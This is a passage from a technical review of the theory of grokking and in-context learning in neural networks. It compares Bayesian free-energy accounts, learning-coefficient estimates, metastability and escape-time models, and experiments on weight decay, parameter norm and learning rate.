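- With a small pool, memorizing has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so the network should go straight to it.
- With a medium pool, memorizing has the lower loss but the higher λ. Ridge regression has the lower free energy when n is small, and memorizing has it when n is large.
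- With a large pool, memorizing has a much higher λ and a smaller advantage in loss, so the switch should come very late.

This account requires n to increase during training, which is more natural for in-context regression than for modular addition because each step brings new sequences. However, networks trained by gradient descent do not sample from a Bayesian posterior, and Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance.

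The resemblance is loose. If n is the number of sequences, the formula gets the order of the two solutions right but puts the switch much too early. Suppose the two solutions differ in loss by only 0.1 and in λ by as much as 1,000. Their free energies are then equal at n ≈ 117,000, which the network passes after about 114 steps. But with a pool of 64 rules, the error on new rules was lowest at step 9,200, after more than 9 million sequences.

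It also predicts that memorizing eventually wins for every finite pool. Carroll and colleagues saw no sign of this above the threshold, and they consider several possible reasons. The network may be unable to implement the memorizing predictor for a large pool, or it may need more training. It may also lose the ability to change, since λ̂ fell late in training in all the networks. Earlier work on a similar transformer found many weights collapsing toward zero at that stage. Another possibility is that gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference. Storage should not be the obstacle, because 362 rules amount to only 2,896 numbers.

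Estimates made during training give mixed support for this explanation. For some medium pools, λ̂ jumped at about the time the network began to move away from ridge regression, as predicted. For larger pools in the medium range, λ̂ jumped little or not at all, possibly because its general decline hid the jump.

### Predicting the switch from the length of a program

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn the same tradeoff into a quantitative model. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. With s for the number of training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

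η = c s^(1−a) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_mem^b − K_gen^b).

ΔL is the generalizing predictor's loss on the training distribution minus the memorizing predictor's, and K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors. The constants a, b and c are fitted to the network's outputs. The exponent is 1 − a because neural networks learn less from each additional example than an ideal Bayesian would.

Wurgaft and colleagues measure each predictor's complexity, K, as a compressed file size. They compress the Python code that computes the predictor, along with any data the code needs, using four standard compression programs, and take the smallest result in bits. The memorizing predictor needs the whole table of rules, so K_mem grows with M by construction, while K_gen stays the same. The measure therefore builds in the two premises about complexity that estimates of λ are supposed to test. It also doesn't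 depend on the network, so the exponent b has to account for how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement.

They tested the model on linear regression and two other tasks, drawing balls from urns and classifying items. For each of 72 combinations of task and network settings, they trained on 11 pool sizes and fitted the three constants to 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time. For linear regression, the model explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformer's predictions. The model's probability of memorizing also correlated at 0.99 with a direct measure of how close the network was to each predictor. This second result is more convincing because they had not fitted the constants to that measure.

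The fit depends on the added exponents, a and b. Without b, the penalty for complexity was far too strong. If each number takes 32 bits, a table of 64 rules is about 16,000 bits long, so with b = 1 the prior odds against memorizing would be about 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ to 1. The fitted b was smaller for wider networks, which memorized more. Without a, the network would have been expected to memorize much sooner than it did.

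Wurgaft and colleagues left out the earliest part of training from their analysis, when neither predictor described the network well. For three of the classification settings, they multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five because the compressed files didn't reflect how easily the network memorized a few items. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway to the memorizing predictor, although according to the model they should reach it.

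The model predicts that the time before a network switches to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the size of the pool, because ΔL shrinks while K_mem grows. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in the urn task, though the last two points deviated from the predicted curve. Other measurements show slower growth. Raventós and colleagues found that the time at which their smaller network was closest to ridge regression grew as M^0.47. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, the step with the lowest error on new rules rose about 5.7-fold as the pool grew eightfold, from 16 to 128 rules. Both of these measurements mark when a network begins to move away from ridge regression, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues measured when it was halfway to memorizing.

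They also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only move toward ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 rules, the networks moved closer to both predictors, and faster toward the memorizing one. The runs ended before the networks memorized. If this trend continued, they eventually would, and the threshold would partly reflect how long training lasts.

### An explanation without competing solutions

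Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reproduce the detour in a model with no competing circuits. They use kernel regression, which keeps its features fixed and predicts an answer from a new input's similarity to the training inputs. As the number of training sequences grows, the method learns simple polynomial parts of the best predictor before complicated ones.

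The model first learns the average rule in the pool, then degree-three terms, each the product of an earlier input, its answer and the current input. These terms are enough to approximate ridge regression. Higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the pool and pull the prediction toward the stored rules. In this account, the generalizing solution is roughly an intermediate stage in learning the memorizing one.

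This predicts that the shape of the pool matters as well as its size. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers by making the pool's higher-order statistics closer to a Gaussian's while keeping the number of rules fixed. The networks memorized much later. The number of stored rules does not predict this difference, and neither does a table's file size, unless the adjustment makes the table harder to compress. λ could still differ between the two pools, but Turnbull and Simon did not estimate it.

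### How the regression task differs from grokking

In grokking the training set stays fixed, so a model can fit it by storing the answers. Storing past sequences would not help in the regression task, because each new sequence has new inputs and noise. The number of stored rules M corresponds to N, while the number of sequences grows with training.

In grokking, a larger n shifts the posterior toward the solution with the lower λ. In the regression task, it shifts the posterior toward memorizing, because memorizing has the lower loss. The critical pool size, at which the two solutions have equal posterior weight, therefore keeps rising as n grows. A critical dataset size for modular addition would not rise with n in this way.

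The transition also runs in the opposite direction, from generalizing to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues note that their tradeoff between loss and λ covers only transitions toward higher complexity. Grokking lowers complexity at nearly equal loss, so the Bayesian account would need the smaller terms of the free energy to explain why memorizing comes first. Gradient descent can also produce that order if it reaches the memorizing solution sooner, as Varma and colleagues assume.

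## Why training may not settle on the preferred solution

Free energy determines how a Bayesian posterior divides its weight between memorizing and generalizing solutions. But a network in training occupies one point in parameter space and moves in small steps, so it can stay for a long time in a solution with almost no posterior weight. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete theory connecting posterior weight to gradient descent, and they use λ only to rank the two solutions.

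### When gradient descent samples from a posterior

The usual argument for such a connection comes from Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They consider gradient descent on random batches with a constant learning rate. Near a minimum, the randomness of the batches keeps the parameters from settling, and they wander around it with a stable distribution. Take a single parameter θ with loss ½aθ², learning rate ε and batch size S, and let b² be the variance of one example's gradient. The wandering parameter has variance

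εb²/(2aS),

while the posterior for N examples has variance 1/(Na). The two agree if ε = 2S/(Nb²), so a suitable learning rate makes ordinary training sample from the posterior.

With many parameters, a single learning rate usually makes training match the posterior only approximately. For instance, if the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature, the parameters spread equally far in every direction, whereas the posterior spreads furthest along the flattest ones. Mandt and colleagues prove that rescaling each step by the inverse of the noise covariance makes the match exact, but standard optimizers don't do this.

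The proof also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong throughout the region, and that the loss curves upward in every direction. The curvature assumption excludes the flat directions that distinguish λ from a parameter count. The noise assumption fails when a network trained on squared error fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero and the batch noise disappears. Without weight decay, the network then stops changing, even if the posterior favors a different solution. Varma and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, as did Truong and colleagues, so those grokking experiments had no batch noise at all.

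Even where the assumptions hold, the result describes only how training moves around a single minimum. To match the posterior, training would have to spend time in each phase in proportion to its posterior probability. Mandt and colleagues note that the time needed to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier.

### A phase transition in a Bayesian network

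Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, avoid this difficulty by assuming that training reaches the posterior. They consider networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise for long enough to reach equilibrium, and then calculate how the weights of each hidden unit are distributed.

For modular addition, they use a network of squaring units like the one Cullen and colleagues studied. At a given frequency, a unit's weights can either stay near zero, meaning the unit has learned nothing about the rule there, or form a wave. When the noise is strong, the state near zero is far more probable. As the noise weakens, the wave states become equally probable and then more probable. Physicists call this a first-order transition, because the new state is already well separated from the old one when the two are equally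 probable.

For p = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, the wave states begin to matter at a noise variance of about 0.227 and dominate below about 0.175. Between these values, only some units have formed waves, and the error in the network's average output falls by about 30%. The posterior can therefore favor a mixture over a range of conditions, which could help explain the partial generalization that Varma and colleagues observed.

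However, the training set in this calculation contains all p² cells, so learning the rule competes with learning nothing rather than with memorizing. Rubin and colleagues also assume a very wide network with small output weights. They add a sixth-power penalty on the weights so that they can analyze the frequencies separately, though they report similar behavior with a more natural penalty.

Their other model, a network learning a cubic function, does have a limited training set. They trained ensembles of 200 networks and found that the transition sharpened as they scaled up the model, as predicted. In his conversation with Kaarel, Dmitry says the theory more or less explains grokking in modular addition with squared error, though he notes that it makes many approximations. But the transition in this theory depends on noise, width and sample size, not on training time. The theory shows that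 a Bayesian network can have well-separated phases, but it doesn't predict how long an ordinary network takes to move between them.

### How a network can get stuck

At ordinary pressure, graphite has a lower free energy than diamond, yet diamonds last because their atoms would have to pass through much less favorable arrangements to become graphite. Physicists call such a state metastable. According to the Arrhenius law, which chemists use for reaction rates, the average time to escape from one is

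τ ≈ τ₀ exp(ΔE/T),

where ΔE is the height of the barrier, T is the temperature and τ₀ is a basic timescale.

Suppose a free-energy barrier separates the memorizing solution from the generalizing one. The time to escape each solution is proportional to the exponential of the barrier's height measured from that solution. The two heights differ by the difference in free energy between the solutions. This difference determines the ratio of the escape times but not how long either one is, and both can be longer than any training run.

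An invented example shows how this produces two thresholds. Suppose the barrier is 200 from both sides at the critical size N*, and each extra example lowers it by 2 for a memorizing network and raises it by 2 for a network that has the rule. The difference between the two free energies therefore changes by 4 per example, about the rate estimated for p = 113. If τ₀ is one step, a run of a million steps can cross a barrier of about 14. A memorizing network then reaches the rule only if the training set has at least 93 more examples than N*, and a network with the rule loses it only if the set has at least 93 fewer. Training ten times as long moves each threshold by about one example.

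Varma and colleagues found such a gap between cutting back the data and training from scratch. But the delay changes too gradually with N for this simple model. In the example, removing one training example multiplies the escape time by about 7. When Power and colleagues removed 1% of their permutation table, or 144 examples, the median time to generalize rose by only 40 to 50%, or about 0.3% per example. The two figures would agree only if the temperature of training were several hundred times that of the posterior. A barrier may still exist, but its height probably does not follow the free-energy difference as closely as the model assumes.

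In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) deliberately trapped a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters in states where it had learned only one or neither of two features. From random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. It took about 5,500 passes from a state with one feature, which they had produced with stronger regularization, and more than 10,000 from a state with neither. The best solution was the same each time, so the starting point alone changed the delay by a factor of up to about 1,000.

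They also varied the learning rate and found that the logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate (R² = 0.991), as the Arrhenius law predicts if batch noise acts as a temperature. These experiments show that trapping can delay learning, but their setup differs from ordinary grokking. A linear network cannot memorize this task, and the delay disappeared when training began from random weights, as grokking experiments normally do. Escape driven by batch noise also cannot explain grokking in networks that train on the whole dataset at every step.

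### Does the fall in free energy predict the delay?

Lakkapragada tested an Arrhenius-type law on modular addition, using the 168 of 500 networks that grokked. For each network, Lakkapragada estimated the free energy after memorization and after grokking, then compared the difference with the logarithm of the number of steps between memorization and grokking. The fitted line had a negative slope and a low R², which Lakkapragada considers consistent with the hypothesis.

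The signs are confusing, though. Under the hypothesis as written, the logarithm of the delay increases with the earlier free energy minus the later one, which would give a positive slope. The hypothesis also assumes this difference is negative, although free energy should fall when a network groks, which would make the difference positive. If the plot uses the written definition, larger falls in free energy went with slightly shorter delays, and the relationship was weak.

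A second test used 60 small networks of the kind in which Chen and colleagues studied pentagons and hexagons. Lakkapragada calls this test inconclusive because the slope was positive with one method of detecting the transitions but negative with a simpler one.

The first test also left out the 332 networks that had not grokked, which may include those with the longest delays. A more basic problem is that Lakkapragada measured only the two endpoints, while the Arrhenius law depends on the barrier between them. Two networks can have the same fall in free energy but very different barriers, so a weak correlation neither confirms nor refutes the law. Lakkapragada lists a method for measuring the barrier as future work.

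### Slow progress without a barrier

There may be no barrier between memorizing and generalizing solutions. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), Zhang, Shang and colleagues found in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that generalizing states occupy much more of the solution space than memorizing ones, and that the number of accessible states does not collapse between the two. The training loss also falls steadily. Even so, networks trained with AdamW spend a long time among states that generalize poorly. Zhang, Shang and colleagues compare this to glass, which drifts toward equilibrium extremely slowly. If they are right, the posterior does favor generalizing solutions, but training reaches them slowly even without a barrier.

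*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that generalization is slow because, once the loss is zero, training becomes a random walk among solutions that fit the training data equally well. A random walk needs about L² steps to cover a distance that directed movement covers in L steps. If memorizing takes 1,000 steps and the generalizing solution is about as far away again, reaching it takes about a million steps, which matches the best-known run of Power and colleagues. The estimate does not match other networks, such as the transformer of Zhu and colleagues, which fit its training set in about 500 steps. That would imply a delay of 250,000 steps, but with 2,000 examples the transformer generalized after about 3,500.

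*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) reports paths between pairs of independently trained networks for p = 97 along which the loss stayed below 0.0015. The researchers conjecture that all low-loss solutions form one connected region. But they define this region by the loss on the full table, which excludes memorizing solutions, so the conjecture does not rule out a barrier between memorizing solutions and those that learned the rule.

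In their other experiment, training more clearly failed to reach the preferred solution. They put (a, b) and (b, a) together in either the training or the validation data. They still trained on half the table, with the same network and training settings. Networks trained on an ordinary random split grokked, but with the symmetric split, validation accuracy stayed low for all ten seeds.

Most cells in the symmetric split come in mirrored pairs, so by a simple count it has about 2,400 distinct sums, compared with about 3,500 for a random split. But 2,400 is still about twice the larger of the two estimates of the critical size for p = 97 (776 and 1,203). Either the estimates are much too low for this network, or training remained in the less probable phase.

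A delay can even arise when there is only one solution to move toward. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, analyze a classifier with a single adjustable threshold b. All positive inputs lie above ε and all negative ones below −ε, so the classifier is always right once b is between −ε and ε. Without regularization, gradient descent moves b exponentially toward x̄, the average of the training inputs. Suppose ε is 0.1 and b starts at 1:

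| Average training input, x̄ | Time until test error is zero |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 0.099 | 6.8 |
| above 0.1 | never |

Training error reaches zero earlier, because b only has to pass the smallest positive example. In this model, the inputs in each class follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, so x̄ falls between −0.1 and 0.1 about 68% of the time with 100 examples and 95% of the time with 400. More data therefore makes generalization more likely without any competition between phases. The model leaves out feature learning, but it shows that a delay and a dependence on dataset size do not establish that two phases exist. In a review of such proposals, Bi and colleagues likewise conclude that delayed generalization and a sharp change do not identify the type of transition.

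### The learning coefficient during training

Cullen and colleagues also tracked λ̂ while networks with 1,024 hidden units grokked at p = 53, averaging over 100 seeds. Estimated from the training data alone, λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy stayed almost constant and validation accuracy rose sharply. We would expect this if the network moved from a complex solution to a simpler one that fits the training set equally well. Panickssery and Vaintrob had reported similar curves in 2023.

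Cullen and colleagues compared λ̂ with an estimate of the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. The two rose and fell together until the end of the grokking transition. After both accuracies had leveled off, λ̂ kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while making the remaining important directions steeper.

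The formula for the estimator in a bowl shows how both can happen. Take nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the values from their experiments on width:

| Curved directions | Curvature of each | Trace | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 188 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 46 |

The trace doubles because it sums curvature with no limit on how much each direction can add, while λ̂ falls because each direction can contribute at most 1/2. λ̂ therefore gives information about complexity that the trace does not.

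The match between λ̂ and validation loss does not show that a lower λ causes the network to generalize. Replacing stored answers with the rule changes the network's structure, which can lower both λ̂ and the validation loss. Other quantities follow a similar course. In the runs of Truong and colleagues, the parameter norm peaked during memorization and was falling when the networks grokked, so one could argue in the same way that a lower norm causes generalization.

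Bayesian theory connects λ with generalization, since the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n, but "new data" here means further draws from the distribution that defines λ. When that distribution contains only the training cells, the formula does not apply to unseen cells. The early rise in λ̂ also fits poorly with a causal account, because training first moved toward greater complexity. Testing for causation would require changing λ while keeping the network's other properties fixed, which none of these studies did.

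### Norm, weight decay and learning rate

Truong and colleagues performed such an intervention on the parameter norm by holding it fixed. These are the median numbers of steps to grok for p = 59, with 40% of the addition table as training data.

| Norm relative to its usual value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
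| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

At the lower learning rate, the delay varied 19-fold even though the training set stayed the same size and the networks ended up learning the rule. Dataset size alone is therefore not enough to predict when a network groks. Changing the weight norm once and then letting it vary freely had little effect, because training soon restored its usual value. The norm also mattered much less in a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales activations and so weakens the link between the size of the weights and that of the output.

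Weight decay normally reduces the weight norm, but it may also keep the hidden layer learning. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian trained networks on 40% of the table for a modulus of 71. They grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. In Tian's analysis, once the output layer has fit the examples, the training signal reaching the hidden layer is roughly proportional to the weight decay. Without weight decay, that signal fades to zero and the hidden units stop improving, even if the generalizing solution would be better.

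The same analysis allows a network to generalize without weight decay if the hidden layer learns enough before the output layer finishes fitting. Tian attributes earlier reports of such cases to small initial weights, a large initial learning rate, or plain gradient descent, which may fit the output layer more slowly than Adam does. In this account, weight decay matters because it keeps training from stalling, whether or not it also makes the rule preferable.

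The learning rate can change which solution a network reaches, as well as how soon. In Tian's runs with a modulus of 127, raising the rate from 0.002 to 0.005 led networks to memorize instead of learning the rule. Tian argues that when data are scarce, useful and memorizing features can both be local maxima of the hidden units' energy. The memorizing features had much higher energy, but small steps kept the units near the useful maxima, while large steps let them reach the memorizing ones. The networks trained at the lower rate generalized because training did not find the features with the highest energy.

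Dmitry reports the opposite tendency. In experiments with Panickssery, large learning rates favored generalization, and smaller ones led to more memorizing even with correspondingly longer training. The best learning rate was intermediate and depended on the network and on p. The two sets of results may therefore come from learning rates on different sides of an optimum.

On these estimates, treating the learning rate as a temperature in the Bayesian account cannot explain why the networks memorized. A hotter posterior might put more weight on a different phase, and raising the rate from 0.002 to 0.005 would divide the effective n by 2.5. But with a coefficient of 8p for the rule and one unit per stored example, the rule's advantage in Tian's setting would only fall from about 17,800 to 15,800, so the posterior would still put overwhelmingly more weight on the rule.
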